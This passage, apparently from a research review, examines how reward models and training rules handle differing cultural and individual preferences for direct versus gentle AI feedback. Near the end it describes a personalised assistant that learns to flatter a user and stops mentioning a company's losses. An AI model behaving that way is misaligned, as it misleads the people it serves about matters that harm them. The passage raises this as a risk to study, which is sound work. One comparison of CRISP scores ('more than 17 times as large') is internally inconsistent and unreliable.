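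Newer models do better when a prompt states the preferences themselves. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models acting as judges and two trained reward models. Its simulated users combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, which covered length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and each comparison was designed to have a correct answer.

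The best model chose correctly about 75% of the time when given the user's full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style, and 42% of the time without a profile. When the prompt contained only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%. That figure partly reflects how the data was selected, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under those conditions. The lower accuracy with the full profile still suggests that the models had trouble picking out the relevant part of a long profile. For directness, a developer might do better to put one clear sentence in the prompt ("This user wants problems named outright") than a long description of the user's background.

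When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models favoured style by an average of about 33 percentage points, unless the prompt specified which mattered more. They still favoured style when the researchers cut the user's profile to four statements about values and four about style. A reward model that follows a user's taste for gentle replies could therefore overlook a difference in content that matters more to that user.

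### Preferences that reward models already have

Ghate and colleagues also ran the models without a profile to see which styles they favoured by default. Most preferred long replies, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. The models also tended to choose cold or formal replies over warm ones, and harder text over easier text. The results on confidence are less clear, because Ghate and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 Mini as favouring confident replies in the main analysis but attribute this preference to five of the six models in the discussion.

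Reward models' defaults on confidence and coldness could distort an experiment on directness, even though neither trait is the same as directness. If the direct replies in a test set were also colder, a reward model could favour them for the coldness alone.

Some of a reward model's defaults come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same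 preferences.

The original Gemma and Llama models differed in the same way before any reward training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and found that the difference was surprisingly durable across different sources and amounts of preference data.

A developer building reward models for several communities should therefore start them all from the same base model. If the model for Korean raters came from Gemma and the one for American raters from Llama, a difference in how much they reward warmth might come entirely from the base models. Preferences inherited from the base model may also matter more for communities with few ratings, because there is less data to override them.

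### Knowing a culture's norms

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can recognise replies that suit a particular culture. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language (including idioms) across ten cultures. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the one appropriate reply out of four. Language models wrote the appropriate replies using accurate notes about the culture and the other three using notes that didn't match it.

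The best model in CARB's main comparison, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, where chance would give 25%. The best conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, scored 73.0%. Values were the hardest area. CARB measures whether a model can match a reply to a culture, which is a different skill from representing disagreement among that culture's members.

Zhang and colleagues also altered some of the replies to see what the scores depended on. Scores from strong reward models changed most when the researchers altered the cultural content, such as the custom described. Scores from weaker models changed more when the researchers removed the name of the culture, translated the reply or rephrased it. A weak model might therefore score a reply higher for mentioning Japan, whether or not its advice suits people there.

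To reduce this problem, the researchers trained judge models to write out culturally relevant criteria before choosing a reply. The training rewarded correct choices and criteria that made the correct choice more likely. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. Most of the gain probably came from the training data, since another method based on the same model scored 75.5% after training on that data.

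*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) goes further by testing norms that the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers collected 1,636 cultural norms and had language models turn them into everyday scenarios from 19 cultures. In one, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell gift, and under the researchers' norm the recipient should open it straight away. General reward models preferred advice to thank everyone warmly and open the gift later in private, which is polite but breaks the norm. The CRISP reward model preferred the advice that followed the norm.

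CRISP uses an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, but its comparisons come from an AI judge instead of divided human raters. The researchers gave the judge the relevant norm, had it score replies from 1 to 5, and treated the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They then had different reward models pick the best of 16 replies to new scenarios. CRISP's picks averaged 3.92, compared with 3.83 for the best general model, which was more than 17 times as large, and 3.60 for random choices. The lead is small, and the evaluation used the same scoring approach as the training labels. But CRISP also did best on a separate benchmark, CultureForest, with 60.2 points, while the general reward models all scored slightly below the 56.9 of random selection.

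Training a policy on these rewards made a larger difference. Qwen3-4B's average score on the new scenarios rose from 3.27 to 3.69 with CRISP and to 3.52 with a general reward model. On CultureForest, its score rose from 56.2 to 57.6 with CRISP but fell to 24.0 with the general reward model. Some of that fall may be due to badly formatted answers rather than culture, since Yuan and colleagues give formatting as the main reason for a smaller drop elsewhere on this benchmark.

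The gift example suggests that a developer can't rely on a general reward model's preference for politeness to select the culturally appropriate reply. CRISP, however, evaluates each reply against a single norm for the culture. If two German founders wanted the same criticism in different words, the reward model would rank the replies the same way for both.

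## Training experiments with one policy for everyone

A developer who has a good reward model for each group may still want to train a single assistant. One policy takes less work to train and test than several, and it can be used without knowing who the user is. The developer then has to combine the groups' rewards, and most of the experiments do this with a rule that favours the worst-off group instead of taking the average.

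### Maximising the lowest reward

The best-known rule of this kind dates from 2024. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed choosing the policy that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

Their method first sorts raters into groups by their choices and learns a reward model for each group. Training then repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy's replies the lowest average score, and adjusts the policy to raise that score. The group being targeted can therefore change during training.

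Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the rule with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns a group's shortfall, which is how much better the group's own ideal policy would do, judged by that group's reward, than a policy trained on the pooled reward. If rewards are linear in a reply's features, then

shortfall ≥ K × ε × (1 − group's share of raters) / β²

where K collects constants that are the same for every group and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. In the two-group example, ε is the difference between how often the groups choose the direct reply, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The minimum shortfall is therefore proportional to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for group A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for group B. Pooling costs both groups something, and it costs the smaller group more.

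The theorem is a good reason not to expect a pooled reward to suit everyone. But it doesn't show that max–min does better, because when groups have different ideals, any single policy falls short for at least one of them.

The experiments are also less decisive than they look. In the first, 80% of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, learned to write positive but long reviews when trained on the pooled reward, and short, positive reviews when trained with the max–min rule. The first group didn't care about length and the second didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both, whereas Groups A and B want opposite things.

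The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and three datasets in which GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different tastes. In one dataset, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were the same size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's. Averaged over the three datasets, the second group preferred the new answers 45% of the time when a single reward was learned from the ten-to-one mix, 53% when it was learned from an equal mix, and 57% under max–min. The max–min version also learned its rewards from equally large groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the equal mix. Most of its improvement over the ten-to-one mix could have come from balancing the raters. Each win rate comes from only 50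 prompts, so its standard error is about seven points.

### What max–min costs

Suppose that a policy gives the direct reply with probability p and the hint otherwise. Counting users as satisfied when they get the reply they would have chosen, the two groups are satisfied

- 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p of the time in group A
- 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p of the time in group B.

An always-direct policy satisfies group A 80% of the time and group B 30%, or 60% on average. Max–min gives p = 0.5, where the lower of the two rates is highest and both groups are satisfied 50% of the time. Compared with the always-direct policy, this raises group B's rate by 20 points but lowers group A's by 30 and the average by 10.

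A softer rule maximises the product of the groups' figures, which economists call Nash social welfare. A very low figure for one group pulls the product down, but gains for the other group still count. *TriAlign* (2026) adds a term of this kind to the usual average. In the two-group example, maximising the product alone, with each group counted once, makes the policy direct 71% of the time.

| Policy | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied | Average over users |
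|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Nash: direct 71% of the time | 63% | 42% | 54% |
| Max–min: direct half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always hint | 20% | 70% | 40% |

The max–min policy is fair in the sense that a coin toss is fair, because an even mix of two replies satisfies everyone half the time, whatever their taste. With only two replies available, max–min produces this even mix whenever at least one group prefers each reply, however small the group or slight its preference. If group B were 1% of users and chose the direct reply 49% of the time, switching from always giving the direct reply to the even mix would lower group A's satisfaction by 30 percentage points and raise group B's by one.

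Brodkey and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which half the users benefit only from one reply and half only from the other. Every fixed mix of the two replies gives an average benefit of 1/2, while choosing the reply by each user's type gives 1. Randomising can spread the benefit more evenly between the two groups but can't raise the average, which is the main argument for separate policies.

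The calculation above compares shares of satisfied users, whereas max–min training compares rewards. Bradley–Terry ratings determine only the difference in reward between two replies, so the zero point of each group's reward is arbitrary. For group A the direct reply is 1.39 points better than the hint, and for group B it is 0.85 worse. If both reward models give the hint a score of zero, any use of the direct reply gives group B the lower score, so the best policy is always to hint. If both give the direct reply zero, the best policy is always to be direct. Centring each group's scores on the midpoint between the replies gives the even mix. The same ratings can lead to any of these three policies, so a developer who uses max–min has to justify the choice of zero for each group.

 

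### Weights that follow the losses

A second method from 2024 applies the same idea without reward models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted direct preference optimisation to minimise the loss of the group whose choices the policy predicts worst. Each group has a weight, and after each step

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × group's loss)

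The method rescales the weights so they add up to one and multiplies each group's training updates by its weight. It also scales up the losses of groups with little data, so that the policy doesn't do worse on those groups just because they appear less often.

Small differences in loss add up over many updates. If one of two groups has a loss 0.3 higher than the other's and the step size is 0.01, its weight rises from 50% to about 57% after 100 updates and 95% after 1,000, unless training closes the gap first.

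A group can have a high loss even when the policy serves it well, because people who choose less consistently are harder to predict. In the two-group example, a model that predicted the exact probabilities would still have an average loss of 0.50 for group A and 0.61 for group B. After 1,000 updates, group B's weight would be about 75%, even though the model's predictions for both groups were already as accurate as possible.

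Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random alternative as the rejected one. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. But the prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each. This makes the experiment a weak test of a policy that treats everyone alike. Using only the most popular answer also removed all disagreement within countries.

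The researchers acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and lower average performance. They also found that it has little advantage over ordinary training when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

Later work has mostly tried to soften these rules or reduce the computation they need. *MPO* (2025) lists unstable training and heavy computation among the practical problems of max–min, and proposes a post-processing method instead. Ding and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues, also in 2024, trained collective policies to maximise the average, the minimum or the Nash product of different parties' rewards.

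*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. Each group keeps its data private and sends only its rewards to a central server. The server tracks h, a running average of each group's reward, and weights each group in proportion to e^((1 − h)/0.1). If two groups have running averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the group at 0.5 gets 73% of the weight. The other group still has some influence, which it would not have under max–min.

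They trained three models on survey questions, with countries as the groups in one dataset and American demographic groups in the other. Adaptive weights improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. Focusing only on the lowest score often did worse than adaptive weighting even for the worst-off group, perhaps because it discards information from everyone else at each step. In one exception, Llama-3.2-3B ranked survey answers for the American groups, and focusing on the lowest score gave the worst-off group 0.294 instead of 0.285 but lowered the average from 0.499 to 0.434.

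These results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, and another model predicted the group preferences used as targets. A reply to the meal-kit founder has to adopt one style, whereas a model can match a country's spread of survey answers by reporting percentages.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

A developer can also keep the same objective and change how the ratings enter training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this with 1,095 participants, including 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three raters per reply.

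Country had no significant effect on ratings of any of the five qualities. Gender, age, politics and ethnicity each affected some of the ratings. According to the abstract, men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. The odds that Black participants would give a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.44 times those of White participants, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. Directness was not one of the five qualities, and people usually classify both countries as low-context, so the lack of a country effect is little evidence about Hall's contrast.

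The researchers then trained seven models with direct preference optimisation, using five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
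| Only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging did almost as well, and it also reduces each disagreement to a single label, so the advantage may come from using how strongly people felt. Majority voting also works poorly with three raters and five options, because all three can easily choose different ones. The researchers broke these ties at random, which may explain why voting did hardly better than using one person's rating. The result for unanimous replies is hard to interpret because raters disagreed on 85% of replies, which left far less training data.

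The rating scale mattered less. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ones by 0.198. The reduction with five-point ratings was 22% larger than with binary ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). But raters only used the five-point scale. The researchers converted those ratings to the shorter scales afterwards and dropped neutral answers from the binary version, so it had less data as well as less detail.

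The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and Ali and colleagues chose versions without the usual safety training, which left plenty of toxicity to remove. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies. A bigger limitation for preference learning is that they didn't ask the participants whether they preferred the trained models, and lower toxicity alone doesn't show that a model serves divided groups.

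Keeping every rating wouldn't by itself help group B. The two-group example already counts every individual vote, and its trained policy is still almost always direct.

### Which groups count

The effect of a rule that protects the worst-off group depends on how the developer divides raters into groups. Suppose a developer divides them by age, and each age group has the same 60/40 mix of people from groups A and B. Every age group then chooses the direct reply 60% of the time, so max–min still produces a policy that is always direct. The people who prefer hints are no better off, although the developer can report that the policy treats all age groups equally.

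Grouping raters by their choices avoids this problem, but the developer has to decide how many groups to look for. Chakraborty and colleagues built their data from two groups and looked for two, and their method sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Real raters are unlikely to divide so neatly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that averaging underserves minorities, but it also relies on controlled data and fixed clusters, and leaves adaptive clustering to future work.

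Small groups cause a further problem because their rewards are noisy. With the method Brodkey and colleagues propose, the total number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If that group made up 4% of users, rather than 40% like group B, the method would need ten times as many comparisons.

Max–min can turn this noise into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a small group prefers the direct reply, as every other group does, and its true rate of choosing it is 55%. With only 20 independent ratings, there is about a 25% chance that fewer than half will favour the direct reply. The developer would then conclude that the group prefers hints and switch everyone from an always-direct policy to the even mix. Requiring a minimum number of ratings, or shrinking small groups' estimates towards the overall average, would reduce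 this risk, but the developer would then take longer to detect a small group that really is different.

### A reply that both groups accept

So far, the policy has had only two replies to choose from. A third might be "The menu and the branding are strong. At these prices, though, you lose six dollars on every box, so the plan will fail unless you charge more or spend less." This compromises on the framing by acknowledging what is good and suggesting a way forward, but it states the verdict as plainly as the blunt reply does.

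Suppose this reply satisfies each group a share s of the time. If s is above 50%, both groups do better than under the even mix. If s is above 60%, the reply also beats the always-direct policy on average, so training on average satisfaction would lead to it without a fairness rule. The choice of rule matters when s is between 50% and 60%. At 58%, for example, a developer who maximises the average would keep the always-direct policy, while one who uses max–min would choose the compromise. The compromise would raise group B's satisfaction from 30% to 58% and lower the average by only 2 points, compared with 10 for the even mix.

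Raters need to compare the compromise reply with the other two, or the reward models will have no direct data for scoring it. The starting model also has to write it often enough for training to find it. Suppose the compromise has a reward 0.41 higher than both other replies and β is 0.1. If the starting model writes it 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy will write it only about 6% of the time. If the starting model writes it 10% of the time, the optimal policy will write it 87% of the time. Developers can raise the starting rate by including examples of considerate but explicit criticism in the earlier stage of training, when the model learns to imitate written answers.

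A compromise could also please nobody, because group A might find the opening praise a waste of time and group B might find the verdict just as harsh despite the praise. If s is below 50%, even the coin toss does better than the compromise. The American experiment by Cox and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since people reacted better to a polite message with a clear recommendation than to a blunt order. But it didn't include people who prefer hints, or compare the polite message with a hint.

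Forced choices can also hide a good compromise. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, one of the three reply positions came first for only 14 of 107 prompts but had majority support for 73, though some of that support is probably due to chance. A developer could estimate s for each group before training by asking raters whether each reply is acceptable, as well as which they prefer.

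## Training experiments with a policy for each group or user

Developers can vary the assistant's style by user instead of looking for one style that suits everyone. They can do this with separately trained models, small add-ons to one model, or prompts. They can choose the style based on the user's group or the user's own behaviour.

### Sending users to the right policy

In the two-group example, a developer could train one policy on group A's ratings and another on group B's, with β at 0.1. Training exaggerates the majority within each group, just as it does with a pooled reward, so the first policy would be direct and the second would hint more than 99.9% of the time. If every user gets the policy for their own group, the share of choices that the assistant satisfies is

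0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

or 76%, compared with 60% for a single direct policy. Group A is no worse off, and group B's rate rises from 30% to 70%.

In practice, some users will get the wrong policy. Each mistake lowers satisfaction by 60 percentage points for a member of group A and by 40 for a member of group B. If the developer misroutes the same share e of both groups, the average is

0.76 − (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4)e = 0.76 − 0.52e

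which falls to 60% when e is about 31%. With more mistakes than that, one direct policy would do better.

A cautious developer can start everyone on the direct policy and switch only the users who probably belong to group B. Switching a user gains 40 points if they belong to group B and loses 60 if they don't, so it helps on average only when the chance that they belong is above 60%. A user who has chosen a hint once has a 70% chance of belonging to group B, so switching them helps on average.

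These figures depend on a strong link between groups and tastes. Suppose the difference were weaker, as the safety datasets suggest, and the groups chose the direct reply 69% and 47% of the time. Correct routing would then match only 63% of choices, and misrouting about 10% of users would cancel the gain. The developer would also need to be about 86% sure of a user's group before switching them to hints, but would be only 77% sure after the user chose hints three times in a row.

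### Adapters and community models

The most thorough method is to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each group. Each copy needs its own storage and safety tests, and the developer has to repeat the work whenever the underlying model changes.

Adapters reduce the storage and computing costs. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a model's large matrices of weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each:

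new matrix = W + B × A

Here W is the original matrix, and B and A are thin matrices that training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer can keep one base model and load the adapter for each user's group. Each adapter still needs testing and enough ratings from its group.

Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, used LoRA to build six "community models" from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They trained each on news or social media with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant. A larger main model then uses the community models' comments in one of three ways:

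- It summarises all the comments in one reply that covers a range of views.
- It picks the comment that best reflects an attribute of the user, such as a religion or political party, and bases its reply on that comment.
- It works out how likely each answer would be after reading each comment, and averages these probabilities using the communities' shares of the population.

Only the second way gives different users different replies. To test it, the researchers asked the system survey questions and checked how often its most likely answer matched the most common answer in an American demographic group. They compared the system with the main model alone and with a router that chose one community model based on the question and passed only that model's comment to the main model.

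| Main model | Alone | One community, chosen by a router | Best of all six comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.1% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.8% | 40.3% | 50.8% |

Routing each question to a single community model did worse than using no community model. One likely reason is that the six political communities were a poor match for attributes such as education, income or sex. Choosing a comment after reading those from all six models avoids some bad matches, but it requires running every model for each question. A specialised model may not serve a group better just because its label seems to fit.

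Feng and colleagues also trained one community model for each continent on descriptions of cultural norms. When these replaced the six political models, ChatGPT's answers matched the survey answers of people in various countries slightly less well. The average distance between the two sets of answers rose from 0.316 to 0.322, where 0 would be a perfect match. Using both kinds of model together lowered it to 0.300. Adding only the Asian model to the political ones reduced the distance for Asian countries by about 5%, and adding only the African model reduced it for African countries by about 7%.

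A continent is far too broad a group for directness, as the differences between Chen and Wang's Korean and Chinese students suggest. The main model may also lose a community's tone when it writes the final reply. In a check of the summarising method, only about half of the community models' comments appeared in the final text. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes a version of the router that can pass the community model's reply straight to the user. That would preserve the tone, but the whole answer would come from a smaller model.

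### Naming a culture in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell a model to answer as someone from a particular culture would. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested how this affects advice. They had eight models answer 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. Each model answered in two ways for each of 12 languages other than English. In the first, it answered in English as a "native speaker" of the language. In the second, it answered a translated question in the language itself, and the researchers translated the answer into English.

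GPT-4o scored the answers for style. Answers from the native-speaker personas were generally more direct, less formal and less attentive to people's feelings than the answers written in the language. The size of the difference varied, and in Spanish there was almost no difference in directness.

One question was about a boyfriend who answers all feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's answer in Korean suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. Its English answer as a "native Korean speaker" suggested warning him that if he couldn't listen, "we're not solving anything".

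The two methods also led to different recommendations. In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less confrontational approach such as mediation. They chose confrontation for 34.1% of the original English questions, 32.3% with a persona and 28.8% in the other languages. Adding a persona therefore reduced confrontation only about a third as much as changing the language did.

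Won and Hu didn't compare the advice with what real speakers would say, so we don't know whether either method produces authentic advice. But a developer who wants "Korean" advice would get noticeably different results from two reasonable methods. The prompt can also change what the assistant recommends, even though the developer may have wanted to change only the wording.

Tests with surveys of values have also given mixed results. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that naming a culture brought GPT models closer to most countries' answers, but didn't help or made the match worse for 19% to 29% of countries and territories. Those models are now old. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Terryn, 2025) tested ten models in 11 languages and found that naming a culture helped more than writing the prompt in its language. Doing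 both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. The models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt.

The format of the question also matters. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) asked GPT-4o to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. Its answers to multiple-choice questions were somewhat closer to real survey answers when it reasoned first, although the margins of error overlap. When it wrote longer text, such as an editorial or a social media post, between 29% and 40% of its answers took no clear side. A survey-style test may therefore be of little use for predicting how a country prompt affects feedback on a business plan.

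A cultural prompt can also exaggerate differences between cultures. *I Am Not Them* (2024) found that models given a cultural identity rejected other groups' values up to three times as strongly as they favoured those of the assigned culture.

All these prompts make the model guess what people from a country prefer. An instruction such as "name problems outright" removes the guess, but the developer still has to find out which instruction each user wants.

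### Steering with a few choices

A user's own choices can supply that information. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) introduced P3L, a method that learns the main ways people's preferences differ, then uses a few of a new user's choices to work out where that user fits. P3L can be trained on anonymous ratings.

P3L first represents each behaviour as a list of numbers and subtracts the list for the rejected behaviour from the list for the preferred one. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, then picks out a few directions from these differences. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, because one person may want more of something that another wants less of. For a new user, each direction gets a weight:

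weight ∝ e^(average log-probability of the user's choices if only that direction mattered)

The weighted directions add up to a reward for that user, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

For directness, one direction might score the direct reply 2 points above the hint, and its opposite might do the reverse. Someone who always chose the direct reply would get weights of 88% on the first direction and 12% on the second, and someone who chose it 30% of the time would get 31% and 69%. Because the formula averages over choices instead of adding them up, three choices and thirty choices in the same proportions give the same weights. The method therefore doesn't keep the weights closer to equal when it has few choices to work from.

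Kalra and colleagues tested P3L with simulated users on simulated driving and robot control, not on language assistants. In the hardest tests, a robot arm in a kitchen had to do whichever task a user preferred, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. The researchers compared the anonymous version with one that could link ratings from the same person.

| Number of possible tasks | User's choices predicted, anonymous | User's choices predicted, with identifiers | Preferred task done, anonymous | Preferred task done, with identifiers |
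|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 83% | 84% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 72% | 78% | 5% | 66% |

With three possible tasks, the two versions predicted users' choices about equally well, but the robot did the right task more than three times as often when training had used identifiers. So a reward model that predicts preferences well doesn't necessarily produce a policy that acts on them. Similarly, with four tasks, variational preference learning (the hidden-variable method by Poddar and colleagues) predicted only 52% of choices, but its robot succeeded 10% of the time, twice as often as the robot trained with anonymous P3L.

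The gap may be smaller for directness, since a language model can already write both direct replies and hints, whereas the robot had to learn to open the microwave. But Kalra and colleagues point out that earlier work on preference directions in language models focused on predicting rewards and didn't train personalised policies. A developer would need to test the replies that a personalised policy writes.

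### Group labels and individual data

Whether a developer should rely on raters' groups or their individual identities depends on how well each predicts ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The raters judged how intimate, offensive, polite or positive texts were, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an arbitrary identifier for the person.

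For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographic information helped a little and the identifier helped much more. Using both was no better than using the identifier alone. For people the model hadn't seen before, neither helped noticeably. An identifier can't help with new people, but demographic information could have if the model had learned how members of each group tend to rate.

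The small benefit of demographic information came almost entirely from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and it largely disappeared for common combinations. The model had apparently used descriptions such as "Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree" to recognise individual raters.

This is good evidence for collecting several ratings from each person, including on tone, since one dataset contained 506 people's judgements of how polite emails were. It is weaker evidence about culture, because every rater was in the United States. Identifiers also don't always help, and in *When the Majority is Wrong*, adding them made predictions worse than using the text alone. Saakyan and colleagues still read the earlier research as showing that people's behaviour and moral values predict safety ratings better than broad demographic groups do, but they note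 that this information is expensive to collect.

The value of individual data on directness depends on why people in the same group choose differently. If each person's taste is stable, 80% of group A always want the direct reply and 20% always want the hint. An assistant that learned each user's taste could match almost 100% of choices. If every member of group A instead has an 80% chance of wanting directness each time, nobody can predict the exceptions, and no policy can match more than 76% of choices.

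The difference shows up quickly if a developer observes a few choices per user and picks the style most likely to satisfy them next time:

| What the developer knows about each user | Choices satisfied if tastes are stable | Choices satisfied if tastes are momentary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| One earlier choice | 100% | 64% |
| Three earlier choices | 100% | 69% |
| Five earlier choices | 100% | 71% |
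| The correct group | 76% | 76% |

If a person's tastes are stable, one of their choices is more informative than their group label, but if their tastes change from moment to moment, a correct label is more informative than even five choices. Real people are probably somewhere in between, and their preferences may also depend on the situation. A founder might want a blunt verdict on a spreadsheet and a gentle one on a eulogy. A developer can test this by asking the same people to judge several matched pairs, some about business and some about personal matters.

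### Stereotypes and mixed identities

Even perfect routing by group makes some people worse off. If tastes are stable, switching group B from the direct policy to hints helps the 28% of all users who are in group B and like hints. But the 12% who are in group B and like directness go from always getting their preferred style to never getting it. With the weaker difference between groups, 21% of users gain their preferred style and 19% lose it because of their group, so the average hardly changes.

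An assistant may stereotype people even when no one has told it their background. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave language models requests for suggestions, each with one of 900 names from 30 cultures. The models often tailored their food, clothing and ritual suggestions to the culture they associated with the name. The study didn't test directness, but a model that uses a name to tailor its suggestions could plausibly use it to adjust its tone too.

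Names are unreliable evidence of a person's culture, because several cultures can share a name and people can have names from cultures they never lived in. In *Name of Thrones*, a study of how language models rank students' status by name, the models ranked East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls, higher when they had a Western first name. A model could therefore treat Grace Nguyen differently from a classmate with the same background who uses a Vietnamese first name.

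How a user reveals their background also affects a model's replies. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of conveying the same background, such as a name or an explicit statement, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The replies were broadly similar but differed enough to change conclusions about bias. An audit that varies only users' names could miss unequal treatment that appears when users say where they come from.

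Language and location have similar problems. Someone who writes in Korean may have grown up in Los Angeles, and someone with a Berlin address may have recently moved from Mumbai. People may also adapt their expectations to the language they are using, as the bilingual employees in Thailand apparently did, so a permanent cultural label could be wrong for a person some of the time.

### Privacy and unequal quality

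Personalisation requires information about users. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system infers people's traits than when people state their preferences. Their article lists possible risks but doesn't measure how often they occur. However, Orlikowski and colleagues found that four demographic traits were enough for a model to recognise some raters.

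For directness, the developer can avoid much of this risk by storing the preference without the reason for it. A note such as "prefers problems named outright" is far less sensitive than a record of the user's nationality or ethnic group, and the assistant can act on it without guessing the user's culture.

Separate policies can also differ in quality. A group with few ratings will have a less reliable reward model, so its members may get worse answers as well as a different tone. Feng and colleagues' first set of community models improved the match with survey answers by 26% for the United States but only 9% for Nigeria. They attribute the gap to their use of mostly American news and social media.

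Correcting the assistant also takes effort, and Kirk and colleagues point out that this burden may fall most heavily on minorities. If the assistant is direct by default, most members of group B have to find and change a setting that most members of group A can leave alone. Members of group B may also have to pay, if personalisation is available only to subscribers.

### Softer wording and weaker warnings

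An assistant that learns to be gentle with a user may end up telling them what they want to hear. Kirk and colleagues list this as a risk of personalisation, because language models already tend to echo users' opinions and feedback from one person can strengthen that tendency. They also don't claim that people would, on reflection, endorse everything a system learns from their behaviour. For example, a founder might give a thumbs-up to every encouraging reply, then lose their savings and be furious to learn that the assistant had stopped mentioning the company's losses.

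A search found no experiments on personalised directness that test whether people with a gentler assistant miss more warnings, but the indirect evidence is worrying. Readers of the "Good job!" note missed much of the criticism behind it, and the reward models that Ghate and colleagues tested usually gave more weight to a user's preferred style than to the user's values. In Won and Hu's study, a prompt about the speaker's background changed the recommended action.

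This harm can be missing from satisfaction rates, because users who misread a hint may still rate the assistant highly if they liked what they thought it said. If a quarter of group B misread the hints they receive, 10% of all users come away with the wrong idea about their plans.

### Letting users choose within limits

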